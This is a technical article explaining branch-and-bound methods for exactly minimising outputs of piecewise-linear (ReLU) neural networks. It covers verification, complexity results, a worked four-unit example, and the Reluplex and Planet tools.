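# Branch-and-bound optimisation over piecewise-linear neural networks

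## Piecewise-linear networks and the optimisation problem

Branch and bound is a general method for finding the exact minimum or maximum of a function that has many local optima. It divides the allowed inputs into parts, computes a bound on the best value the function could reach in each part, and discards the parts that cannot contain the optimum. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to trained neural networks, mostly for verification, which means proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some region, or finding an input for which it does not. The method suits networks made of linear pieces because finding the exact optimum over one piece takes little computation, but the number of pieces can be very large.

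### Networks and activation states

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. The hidden layers, which are all those before the output, then apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, u), which outputs u when u is positive and zero otherwise. With an input vector x and two hidden layers, the whole computation is:

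- u₁ = W₁x + b₁, then h₁ = max(0, u₁)
- u₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, then h₂ = max(0, u₂)
- y = W₃h₂ + b₃

Training has already finished, so the weights and biases are plain numbers and x is the only unknown.

In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) call a unit active when its input u is at least zero and inactive otherwise. An activation state records whether each unit is active. A partial activation state leaves some units undecided.

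Once the activation state is known, nothing nonlinear remains. Each active unit multiplies its input by 1 and each inactive unit multiplies it by 0, so the network above becomes

y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros. Multiplying out gives y = Tx + t for some matrix T and vector t, and Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write out both for any number of layers. (A function with a constant term is strictly speaking affine, but the literature mostly says linear.)

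The formula holds only for inputs that produce that state. Each unit contributes one condition, u ≥ 0 if it is active and u ≤ 0 if it is inactive. Within the state, every u is a linear function of x, so each condition cuts the input space along a flat surface. The inputs that satisfy all the conditions form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Neighbouring polyhedra share a boundary where some u equals zero, and their formulas agree there.

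Some states contain no inputs. Huchette and colleagues give an example of three units acting on a two-dimensional input, whose inputs are 2.3x₁ − 1.9x₂ + 0.6, −0.9x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 4.8 and 3x₂ − 5. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight conceivable states must be empty. Here, no input makes all three units inactive. The third unit is inactive only if x₂ is at most 5/3. In that case, the second is inactive only if x₁ is above 4, and the first only if x₁ is below 1.2.

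*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines a piecewise-linear network as one whose input region divides into polyhedra, with a single linear function on each. Such a network can include ReLU, convolutions, max pooling and, after training, batch normalisation, but not smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh.

### Linear programs

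A linear program is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function over the points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Those points form a polyhedron, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Because the region is convex and the function is linear, if no small step from a point improves the function, no large step does either. When the region is bounded, the best value occurs at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves along edges from corner to corner, never to a worse one, until it reaches an optimum. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice the number of steps grows roughly linearly with the size of the problem, but that since 1972 theorists have built examples on which particular versions of the method need exponentially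 many. Other algorithms are guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but all linear-programming software still includes the simplex method.

So for one complete activation state, finding the lowest output is one linear program: minimise Tx + t over the polyhedron of that state.

### Two optimisation problems

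Strong and colleagues pose two problems about a trained network. The first, output optimisation, is to find the largest value of a linear function of the output, c·f(x), over a given region of inputs. For example, if a network steers a car from camera images and each pixel may be wrong by up to 5%, the problem is to find how far the network could mistakenly turn the wheel.

In the second problem, the output region is given and the search optimises the input. The task is to find the smallest change to a particular input x₀ that moves the output into that region, which is usually a set of mistakes. An example is finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mistake a person for a stop sign. Strong and colleagues measure the change by its largest absolute component, the L∞ norm, partly because it keeps everything linear. They add a variable s, require every component of x −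 x₀ to lie between −s and s, and minimise s.

Output optimisation can be written as minimising a scalar output f(x) over a bounded region of inputs, since maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative.

### From a property to the sign of a minimum

Verification has a yes-or-no answer, but Bunel and colleagues turn it into a minimisation problem by adding layers to the network. If the property is that c·y > b for every allowed input, where y is the original output, they append a linear layer with weights c and bias −b, so that the new output is f(x) = c·y − b. The property is true if the minimum of f is positive; otherwise, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample.

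Properties with several parts need a unit that takes a maximum. "c·y > b or c′·y > b′" holds exactly when

max(c·y − b, c′·y − b′) > 0.

For "and", the smaller of the two must be positive, and a minimum is a maximum with the signs turned round:

−max(−(c·y − b), −(c′·y − b′)) > 0.

A maximum can be computed with a ReLU and some addition, because max(p, q) = p + max(0, q − p). Repeating this construction covers any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities. The most common case in the literature is classifier robustness, where the correct label must score higher than every other label for every image within a small distance of a given one. This property joins one inequality for each other label with "and", and the extended network outputs the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

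Bunel and colleagues point out that the conversion does not make the problem any easier. It does allow a single procedure to handle complicated properties, and a positive minimum also gives the margin by which the property holds. If only a yes or no is needed, the search can stop as soon as it proves that the minimum exceeds zero, which means the property holds, or finds an input with an output of zero or below, which means it fails.

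### Why the obvious methods fail

Machine learning usually minimises functions by gradient descent, which moves repeatedly in the direction that lowers the output fastest. It is quick and often finds counterexamples, but it stops wherever the slope is zero or no nearby point is better, and it cannot establish whether a lower value exists elsewhere. For example, let f(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 1. Below 0.9 the unit is inactive and the function is flat at 1, so a descent that starts at 0.5 never moves, even though the true minimum is −1, at x = 1. Restarting from many points makes such a miss less likely but cannot rule it out. Gradient descent does give an upper bound, because the minimum can be no higher than the output at any input tried.

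The other obvious method is to solve a linear program for every activation state and take the smallest result, which is the exact minimum. However, a network with N units has 2^N states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on networks of 300 ReLU units, small by modern standards, for which 2^N is about 2 × 10^90. They report that when a general-purpose solver has to handle each ReLU as an either-or choice, the exponential growth also appears in practice, and the approach works only for very small networks.

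Most of those states are empty. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for networks with random weights and under mild conditions, the average number of non-empty states grows at most like N to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space while training networks on handwritten digits. The count began near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

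How much skipping the empty states helps depends on the number of inputs. For 300 units and five inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb, N^d/d! with N the number of units and d the number of inputs, gives about 20 billion regions. That is a large number of linear programs, but not an absurd one. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, more than the network has units, and in that case their bound returns to 2^N. Enumeration is still impractical for images even if it skips the empty states. Any workable method has to rule out large groups of states at once, without visiting them.

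### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which would explain why nobody has found a fast method that always works. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for all problems in NP. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause of the form "p or q or r" holds. It represents each clause with one ReLU, using the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r), where 1 means true and 0 means false. This expression equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these expressions, so it reaches the number of clauses only when every clause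 holds.

The result is correct, but the proof by Katz and colleagues contained errors. Sälzer and Lange (2021) challenged the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and their longer journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explains the errors and how to fix them. One error concerns the inputs, which represent true or false but are real numbers, so they could take a value such as 1/2. Katz and colleagues had added ReLU units to rule out such values, but every value between 0 and 1 passes their test. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

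The second error was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation state. Fixing that state reduces the problem to a linear program, and linear programs with rational coefficients have solutions of manageable length. This proof is more informative because it shows that the difficulty lies in the on/off choices. If the number of ReLU units stays below some constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that with no ReLU units, each verification question is a single linear program. But Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

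Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, that even approximating the maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also showed that, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) addresses whether hard examples depend on weights that line up too exactly to occur in practice. It adds random noise to every weight and bias of a hard network and proves that, again under a standard assumption, no exact verifier is fast on average for every network perturbed this way.

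These results concern the worst case over an infinite family of networks. They do not determine how long a particular trained network will take to verify, and Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Many are not, partly because a large share of the units may never change sign over a small input region. Only the remaining units need a decision, so the relevant N can be far below the size of the network. Bunel and colleagues found that difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as on the network. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their 300-unit networks, which were prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The simplex method is an encouraging precedent because it performs well in practice despite a bad worst case. However, linear programming also has other algorithms with a polynomial guarantee, which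 exact verification lacks.

### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier takes a network and a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if every "holds" or "violated" it returns is correct. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one, and incomplete if it sometimes has to return "unknown". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses "sound" and "complete" in nearly this way.

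Many authors define soundness and completeness differently. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), soundness covers only the answer "holds". The correctness of "violated" is part of completeness, and finishing in finite time is a third requirement, termination. Strong and colleagues also call an algorithm complete if the violations it reports are real. Taken literally, this means that an algorithm that never reports a violation is complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete algorithm as one that recognises every true property, so a program that always answered "holds" would be complete. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only show that some false properties are false. This includes gradient attacks, although every counterexample they return is genuine; in the sense defined above, they are sound and incomplete. Katz and colleagues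 use the terms for a set of inference rules, which is complete if there is always some sequence of steps that leads to an answer. Whether a program finds that sequence depends on the order in which it applies the rules.

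## The search procedure, with a worked example

A partial activation state fixes some of a network's ReLU units as active or inactive, and represents the group of complete states that match those choices. If k of N units are fixed, the group contains 2^(N−k) states. Branch and bound tries to discard the whole group. If it cannot, it fixes one more unit, which splits the group in two, and tries again on each half.

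The result is a binary tree. The root fixes no units and covers the whole input region, and every other node adds one decision to its parent's. Each node has a relaxed linear program, whose solutions include everything the network can do at that node and some things it cannot. A textbook chapter, *The Branch and Bound Method*, gives the two properties of a relaxation that the search depends on. The relaxed optimum is at least as good as the true one, so in a minimisation it is a lower bound. If the relaxed optimum is a solution of the original problem, it is also that problem's optimum.

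### The steps

The following version splits on ReLU units and follows the algorithm of Bunel and colleagues. The incumbent is the best actual input found so far, and an open node is one that might still contain a better input.

1. Solve the relaxed program for the whole input region. Its minimum is the first lower bound. Run the network on a real input, such as the x in the relaxed solution, and make it the first incumbent.
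2. Pick an open node.
3. Split it on an unstable unit, making that unit active in one child and inactive in the other.
4. Solve each child's relaxed program to get its lower bound.
5. Run the network on a real input from each child.
6. If one of these outputs is lower than the incumbent's value, make that input the new incumbent.
7. Discard every node, old or new, whose lower bound is not below the incumbent's value.
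8. Set the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound among the open nodes, or to the incumbent's value if there are none left.
9. Stop if the gap between the incumbent's value and the global lower bound is at most a chosen tolerance ε. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Bunel and colleagues leave out step 1. They start with an upper bound of +∞ and a lower bound of −∞, and split straight away. Bounding the whole region first requires solving one linear program and sometimes makes splitting unnecessary.

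The steps leave open which node to pick, which split to make and how to compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues call these the search strategy, the branching rule and the bounding method. These choices greatly affect the speed of the search but, within limits set out below, do not change the answer.

A node closes, meaning that the search never returns to it, in any of these cases:

- Its program is infeasible. No point satisfies all the constraints, so no allowed input produces that combination of active and inactive units.
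- Its relaxed solution obeys every ReLU. The hidden values in the solution are then the ones the network really computes from that x, so the lower bound is a real output and nothing else in the node is lower.
- Its lower bound is not below the incumbent's value.

The lecture slides *Branch and Bound* call these pruning by infeasibility, by optimality and by bounding. The algorithm tests only the bound, which covers all three. An infeasible program has a minimum of +∞ by convention, so its bound is never below the incumbent. When a relaxed solution obeys every ReLU, running the network on its x gives an output equal to the node's bound. Once the incumbent is at least as low as that output, the bound cannot be below it.

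Strong and colleagues illustrate all three cases with a small tree for a maximisation problem. After two splits, one node has a relaxed solution that satisfies every ReLU constraint, with a value of 9. The search prunes the branch beside it because that branch's upper bound is 7, which is less than 9. The last node is infeasible, so the maximum is 9.

### A worked network

The network below has one input, x, which lies between −4 and 4, and one hidden layer of four units:

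- h₀ = max(0, x + 4)
- h₁ = max(0, x + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x)
- h₃ = max(0, x − 3)
- f = 5 − h₀ + 3h₁ − 3h₂ + 3h₃

The task is to find the minimum of f. The range of x gives a range for each unit:

| Unit | Range of its input | Range of its output | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | always active |
| h₁ | −3 to 5 | 0 to 5 | unstable |
| h₂ | −4 to 4 | 0 to 4 | unstable |
| h₃ | −7 to 1 | 0 to 1 | unstable |

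Since h₀ is always x + 4, only three units need a decision, and they have eight activation states. Four of these are empty, because h₂ cannot be active while h₁ is inactive, nor h₃ while h₂ is. With a network this small it is easy to write out the other four and see the answer in advance:

| Range of x | Active among h₁, h₂, h₃ | f | Values at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | none | 1 − x | 5 and 2 |
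| −1 to 0 | h₁ | 4 + 2x | 2 and 4 |
| 0 to 3 | h₁, h₂ | 4 − x | 4 and 1 |
| 3 to 4 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | 2x − 5 | 1 and 3 |

The function has two low points, 2 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 3.

The crudest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic, which treats the units' ranges as independent. It sets h₀ and h₂, which lower the output, to their largest values and the other two units to their smallest, giving 5 − 8 + 0 − 12 + 0 = −15. No input produces an output near −15, because h₂ = 4 requires x = 4 and h₁ = 0 requires x ≤ −1.

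The relaxed program does better because all the units share one x. For each unstable unit, it allows any output between the real one and a straight line that joins the two ends of the unit's graph. For h₂ the line is (x + 4)/2. The output f falls as h₂ rises, so the optimum puts h₂ on that line. It puts h₁ and h₃ as low as they can go, which is at their real values. For a given x, the lowest relaxed output is therefore

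1 − x + 3·max(0, x + 1) − (3/2)(x + 4) + 3·max(0, x − 3).

This equals 5 at x = −4, −2.5 at x = −1, −0.5 at x = 3 and 3 at x = 4, and it is linear in between. So the root's lower bound is −2.5, at x = −1. The relaxed solution has h₂ = 1.5 there, but the network computes h₂ = 0 and outputs 2. The first incumbent is therefore x = −1 with a value of 2, and the true minimum lies between −2.5 and 2.

The search now splits on h₂, the only unit whose relaxed value differed from its true value. In the active child, x is at least 0 and h₂ equals x, so the lowest relaxed output is 4 − x + 3·max(0, x − 3). Its minimum is 1, at x = 3, where the real output is also 1, and x = 3 becomes the incumbent. In the inactive child, x is at most 0 and h₂ is 0, so the lowest relaxed output is 1 − x + 3·max(0, x + 1). Its minimum is 2, at x = −1, which is above the incumbent's value of 1, so the search closes this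 child. No open nodes remain, so the minimum of f is 1.

| Node | Range of x | Lower bound | Relaxed optimum at | Real output there | Incumbent's value afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −4 to 4 | −2.5 | x = −1 | 2 | 2 | split on h₂ |
| h₂ active | 0 to 4 | 1 | x = 3 | 1 | 1 | closed: obeys every ReLU |
| h₂ inactive | −4 to 0 | 2 | x = −1 | 2 | 1 | closed: bound not below 1 |

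Taking the inactive child first would make no difference, because its bound of 2 would only equal the incumbent's value at that point. The search also produces no infeasible nodes. Splitting the inactive child on h₃ would have produced one, because an active h₃ requires x ≥ 3 and an inactive h₂ requires x ≤ 0.

The search covered all eight activation states with three linear programs. The saving is small, because four programs would be enough if we knew in advance which states were non-empty. But both children closed while h₁ and h₃ were still undecided, so each settled four states with one program. In larger networks, the groups of states settled together are far larger.

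### Why the answer is correct

The thing to prove is that the search never throws away an input better than its final answer. Let U be the incumbent's current value. At every moment of the search, each allowed input x either lies in an open node or has f(x) ≥ U. This is true at the start, when the root is open and contains every input, and each operation preserves it:

- **Splitting.** The chosen unit receives some input u when the network runs on x. If u ≥ 0, x belongs to the active child, and if u ≤ 0, to the inactive child. No x is lost.
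- **Closing a node.** Take any x in the node. Together with the hidden values that the network computes from it, x satisfies every constraint of the relaxed program. So f(x) is at least the node's lower bound, which is at least U. If the program is infeasible, the node has no such x.
- **Replacing the incumbent.** This only lowers U, so any x with f(x) ≥ U still satisfies that condition.

When no open node is left, f(x) ≥ U for every allowed x. Since U is the output at an allowed input, it is the minimum. If the search stops earlier with a gap of at most ε, every x in an open node has an output of at least U − ε, so the incumbent is within ε of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to an interrupted search. For example, stopping the worked example after its first program would show only that the minimum is between −2.5 and 2.

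The proof requires only that the bounds are valid, that every input of a parent belongs to at least one child, and that the incumbent is a real input. Bunel and colleagues also require that the children have no input in common. A ReLU split does not strictly meet this condition, because an input with u = 0 belongs to both children. The overlap is harmless because at worst the search examines a few inputs twice. If an input belonged to neither child, the search could miss a counterexample.

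### Why the search ends

Every split fixes an undecided unit. So with N unstable units at the root, no path down the tree has more than N splits, and the tree has at most 2^(N+1) − 1 nodes.

A node with every unit fixed always closes. Its linear program represents one complete activation state exactly, with no relaxation. Either the program has no solution, or its minimum is an output the network actually produces, because the region is bounded and includes its boundary. Strong and colleagues base their guarantee of termination on this fact.

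The search is only worth using if nodes close early. In the worst case, it solves one program for every activation state and another at every node on the way down, which for the worked network means 15 programs instead of eight.

To terminate, the search also needs a bound that becomes exact once every unit is fixed, and not every valid bound does. For example, when h₁ and h₂ are active and h₃ is inactive, x lies between 0 and 3, and f is 4 − x, with a minimum of 1. Interval arithmetic still treats the units as independent and gives a lower bound of 5 − 7 + 3 − 9 = −8. A search with no other bound could not close this node and would have no unit left to split. It would need a linear program or a different kind of split, such as dividing the range of x.

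### Yes-or-no questions

To check only whether the minimum is positive, Bunel and colleagues start the algorithm with an upper bound of 0 instead of an incumbent's value. The algorithm closes a node once its lower bound is above 0. It stops at the first counterexample, and if it closes every node, the property holds.

On the worked network, the property f > 0 takes the same three programs as the full minimisation. The root's bound of −2.5 proves nothing, the real output of 2 refutes nothing, and after the split both children have bounds above 0. Other thresholds, which amount to subtracting a constant from f, need less work:

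| Property | Answer | Programs solved | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| f > −3 | holds | 1 | the root's bound is −2.5 |
| f > 0 | holds | 3 | the children's bounds are 1 and 2 |
| f > 1.5 | violated | 2, if the active child comes first | f = 1 at x = 3 |
| f > 2 | violated | 1 | f = 2 at x = −1 |

The search needs to split only when the threshold lies between the root's lower bound and the first incumbent's value. A property that holds or fails by a wide margin can therefore be quick to decide, even when finding the network's exact minimum would take a long time.

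The property f > 1 is false, because the minimum is exactly 1. But the algorithm as printed keeps a node only if its bound is strictly below the threshold, and records a new upper bound only if that is also strictly below the threshold. The active child fails both tests, so the algorithm would drop it and report that the property holds. To fix this, the algorithm should keep a node whose bound equals the threshold and count an output equal to the threshold as a violation.

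A yes-or-no search can also work without an objective. It adds the constraint f ≤ 0 to the relaxed program and closes the node if no solution remains. This single check covers both a lower bound above 0 and a relaxed program that was already infeasible. An output of exactly 0 satisfies the constraint, so ties cause no trouble.

Conversely, a series of yes-or-no questions can narrow down the minimum by bisection. Starting from the worked network's range of −2.5 to 2, each answer halves the range, so it takes nine questions to narrow it to less than 0.01. Each question requires its own search, which covers much of the same tree as the others. Strong and colleagues treat bisection as a baseline to improve on, and build the optimisation into a single search, in which a counterexample becomes the incumbent instead of ending the run.

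### Origins in integer programming

Branch and bound was developed for integer programming almost 60 years before it was used on ReLU networks. An integer program here is a linear program in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems* (Land and Doig, 1960) gave an algorithm that first solves the linear program without the whole-number requirement. If a variable that must be whole has a fractional value in the solution, the algorithm branches on that variable. The state of a ReLU unit is also a whole-number variable, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, so minimising the output of a ReLU network is an integer program with some continuous variables.

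Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, credits the method to three sources. In 1957 Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne described a best guess, a collection of sets that might contain a better solution, and a linear relaxation of each set. These correspond closely to the incumbent, the open nodes and their relaxed programs, but Markowitz and Manne said they were not presenting an automatic algorithm. Willard Eastman's 1958 doctoral thesis gave a complete algorithm, with a search tree, for small cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Doig and Land supplied the general algorithm, which they tested on desk calculators because they had no access to an electronic computer.

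Land and Doig's 1960 algorithm, as Cook explains, creates a separate child for each whole number the variable might take. Modern versions usually create two, one for values up to the variable's fractional value and one for values above it. The two schemes are identical for a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so the difference does not matter for networks. The name "branch and bound" dates from a 1963 paper on the travelling salesman problem. According to *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023), the 1960 algorithm is still the only available method for general integer programs that also have continuous variables.

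### Reluplex and Planet

The first searches designed for ReLU networks of a useful size came from research on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical or arithmetical conditions has any solution. They therefore checked whether a counterexample exists and did not compute a minimum. They were not presented as branch and bound.

Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It keeps a value for every variable at each step, and changes these values to repair violated linear constraints first, then mismatched ReLU units. A repair may break something else, which then needs repairing.

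Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between 0 and 1, by searching for an x that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the procedure raises it to 0.5, and the equation for the output then forces the first unit's output up to 0.5 as well. That unit's input is still 0, so the procedure raises it to match, which forces x to 0.5. The second unit now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0. These values satisfy every constraint, so the search ends without a split.

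Repairs can repeat indefinitely, so Reluplex splits on a unit once it has repaired it five times. Katz and colleagues prove that any fixed limit on repairs guarantees termination, provided that the simplex steps follow a rule that prevents cycling. In their experiments on 300-unit aircraft networks, fixing about 10% of the units was often enough for the resulting bounds to fix all the others. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 per network, and the deepest chain of splits was 47 on average. Closing a node at that depth can rule out as many as 2^253 activation states.

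*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes a tool called Planet. Planet uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, to choose the units' states one at a time. Before each new choice, Planet solves a relaxed linear program, whose constraints include the property's violation, to check whether the current partial state is still possible. If the linear program is infeasible, the solver backtracks. If it is feasible and every unit is fixed, the linear program is exact, and Planet reports a counterexample.

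Because the property is already a constraint, Ehlers can use the linear program's objective to push the outputs of undecided units down towards their true values, so that the relaxed solution satisfies as many ReLUs as possible. Planet records the states of the units that do, and does not solve another linear program when the SAT solver later chooses those same states.

Planet also handles max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, by choosing which input is largest. Ehlers tested it on a network for handwritten digits with 48 pooling units of 16 inputs each and 18 ReLU units. That makes 2^210 combinations (Ehlers gives 2^162, apparently an arithmetic error). Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. With a 12% limit, it had not reached an answer after four hours.

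Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, pointed out that both tools are branch and bound with a threshold of 0:

| | Reluplex | Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of nodes | no priority | no priority |
| Split | a unit that has needed many repairs | a unit chosen by the SAT solver |
| Lower bound | feasibility of a loose relaxation | feasibility of a tighter relaxation |
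| Real inputs | whenever the repairs succeed | only when every unit is fixed |

The correspondence is good but not perfect. Bunel and colleagues write that Planet has no heuristic for choosing splits, whereas Ehlers leaves the choice to the SAT solver's heuristics, which were not designed for neural networks. Both tools also learn from closed nodes which combinations of decisions can never work, and use those combinations to close other nodes. Bunel and colleagues' algorithm has no step for this, and they mention it as an extra.

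The 2018 algorithm is described in terms of dividing the input region. The 2020 version replaces "domain" with "problem" throughout, so that the description also covers splits on a ReLU unit. A common description makes the parts of different verifiers interchangeable. For example, a single search can combine Planet's better relaxation with Reluplex's better method for finding counterexamples early. By recombining and improving such parts, Bunel and colleagues obtained verifiers that were in some cases almost 100 times faster than the earlier tools.

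## The relaxed linear program at each node

The lower bound at a node comes from a linear program that replaces the graph of each undecided ReLU with a convex region. Smaller regions give a higher bound, so the node can be pruned sooner. The size of each region depends on the range of the unit's input, so much of the computation at a node goes into finding those ranges.

### From an exact encoding to a triangle

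From here on, z is a unit's input, h is its output, and l and u are known lower and upper bounds on z. (In the sections above, u stood for the input.) Only unstable units, those with l < 0 < u, need a relaxation.

Integer programming describes such a unit with an extra variable δ, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. Bunel and colleagues use an encoding by Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake:

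- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
- δ is 0 or 1

If δ is 1, the fourth line becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If δ is 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z cannot be positive. In both cases h is exactly the ReLU of z, however loose the bounds l and u are, provided they are valid.

The bounds start to matter once δ can take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the integer program into a linear one. As δ grows, the limit uδ rises and the limit z − l(1 − δ) falls, because l is negative. The largest h that satisfies both is at the point where they meet:

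uδ = z − l(1 − δ), so δ = (z − l)/(u − l).

Substituting this δ into h ≤ uδ gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound on h is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the two ends of the unit's graph. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). No smaller convex region contains the graph. The variable δ no longer appears in the constraints, so the linear program needs only z and h.

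In the relaxed solution at the root of the worked network, h₂ = 1.5 corresponds to δ = 0.375. The other units can take whole-number values of δ at that point, so Land and Doig's rule would also have split on h₂.

Reluplex uses a looser region. It keeps h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z but replaces the sloping line with h ≤ u, where u is the unit's largest possible output. For h₂, this region has three times the area of the triangle. It allows h₂ = 4 at x = −1, and the root's lower bound falls from −2.5 to −10, which is still tighter than the −15 from interval arithmetic.

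### The program for a node

The whole program minimises f over the inputs and all the hidden values. Its constraints are the limits on the input, one equation z = w·h′ + b for each unit, where h′ is the previous layer's output, and the following for each ReLU:

| State of the unit at this node | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Active | h = z, z ≥ 0 |
| Inactive | h = 0, z ≤ 0 |
| Undecided | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) |

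At the root of the worked network, after substituting h₀ = x + 4, the program is to minimise 1 − x + 3h₁ − 3h₂ + 3h₃ subject to

- −4 ≤ x ≤ 4
- h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x + 1, h₁ ≤ 5(x + 4)/8
- h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ x, h₂ ≤ (x + 4)/2
- h₃ ≥ 0, h₃ ≥ x − 3, h₃ ≤ (x + 4)/8

In each child, a split replaces one unit's triangle with one of the triangle's two lower edges. Splitting on h₁, for example, replaces the second line of constraints with h₁ = x + 1 and x ≥ −1 in the active child, and with h₁ = 0 and x ≤ −1 in the inactive child. Both edges lie inside the triangle, so every feasible point of a child's program is also feasible for its parent's, and a child's bound is never lower than its parent's.

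The split does not change the other units' triangles. These triangles remain valid, but they may be larger than necessary because the child covers fewer inputs than its parent.

### Intermediate bounds

The bounds l and u on the hidden units' inputs are called intermediate bounds. Interval arithmetic computes them with the least work. To get the lower bound on z, it multiplies each positive weight by the smallest possible value of its input and each negative weight by the largest, then sums the products and adds the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the smallest and largest values. Applying the ReLU to both bounds gives the range of h, which is then used to compute the bounds for the next layer.

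Interval arithmetic is exact for the first hidden layer, as long as each input has its own independent range. It loses accuracy in later layers because the units share inputs. Suppose the worked network had a second hidden layer containing a unit with input h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 5 and h₂ between 0 and 4, interval arithmetic gives this input a range of −4 to 5. The true range is 0 to 1, so the unit is always active.

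Planet gets tighter bounds from the relaxation. It takes the constraints for all the layers before the unit, then minimises z to get l and maximises z to get u. For h₁ − h₂ this gives −1.5 and 2.5, a range less than half as wide as the interval result, but the unit is still undecided. Once every unit in a layer has bounds, Planet adds their triangles to the program for the next layer. The programs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed in order.

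This requires solving two linear programs per hidden unit before solving the one for f. A network with a million hidden units would need about two million.

### Refreshing the bounds after a split

Because a child covers fewer inputs than its parent, recomputing its intermediate bounds can shrink the triangles of units that the split did not touch. In the worked network, this decides whether a split on h₁ is worth anything:

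| Child | Range of x | Bound with the old line for h₂ | Limit on h₂ after refreshing | Bound after refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ active | −1 to 4 | −2.5, at x = −1 | h₂ ≤ 4(x + 1)/5 | 0.4, at x = 3 |
| h₁ inactive | −4 to −1 | −2.5, at x = −1 | h₂ = 0 | 2, at x = −1 |

Splitting on h₁ without refreshing the bounds does not improve the relaxed optimum. The root's relaxed solution, with x = −1 and h₁ = 0, is already correct for h₁ and lies on the border between the two children, so it remains feasible in both. The error is in h₂, whose triangle has not changed. Refreshing the bounds shows that h₂ must be off in the inactive child, and it lowers the upper line of h₂'s triangle in the active child.

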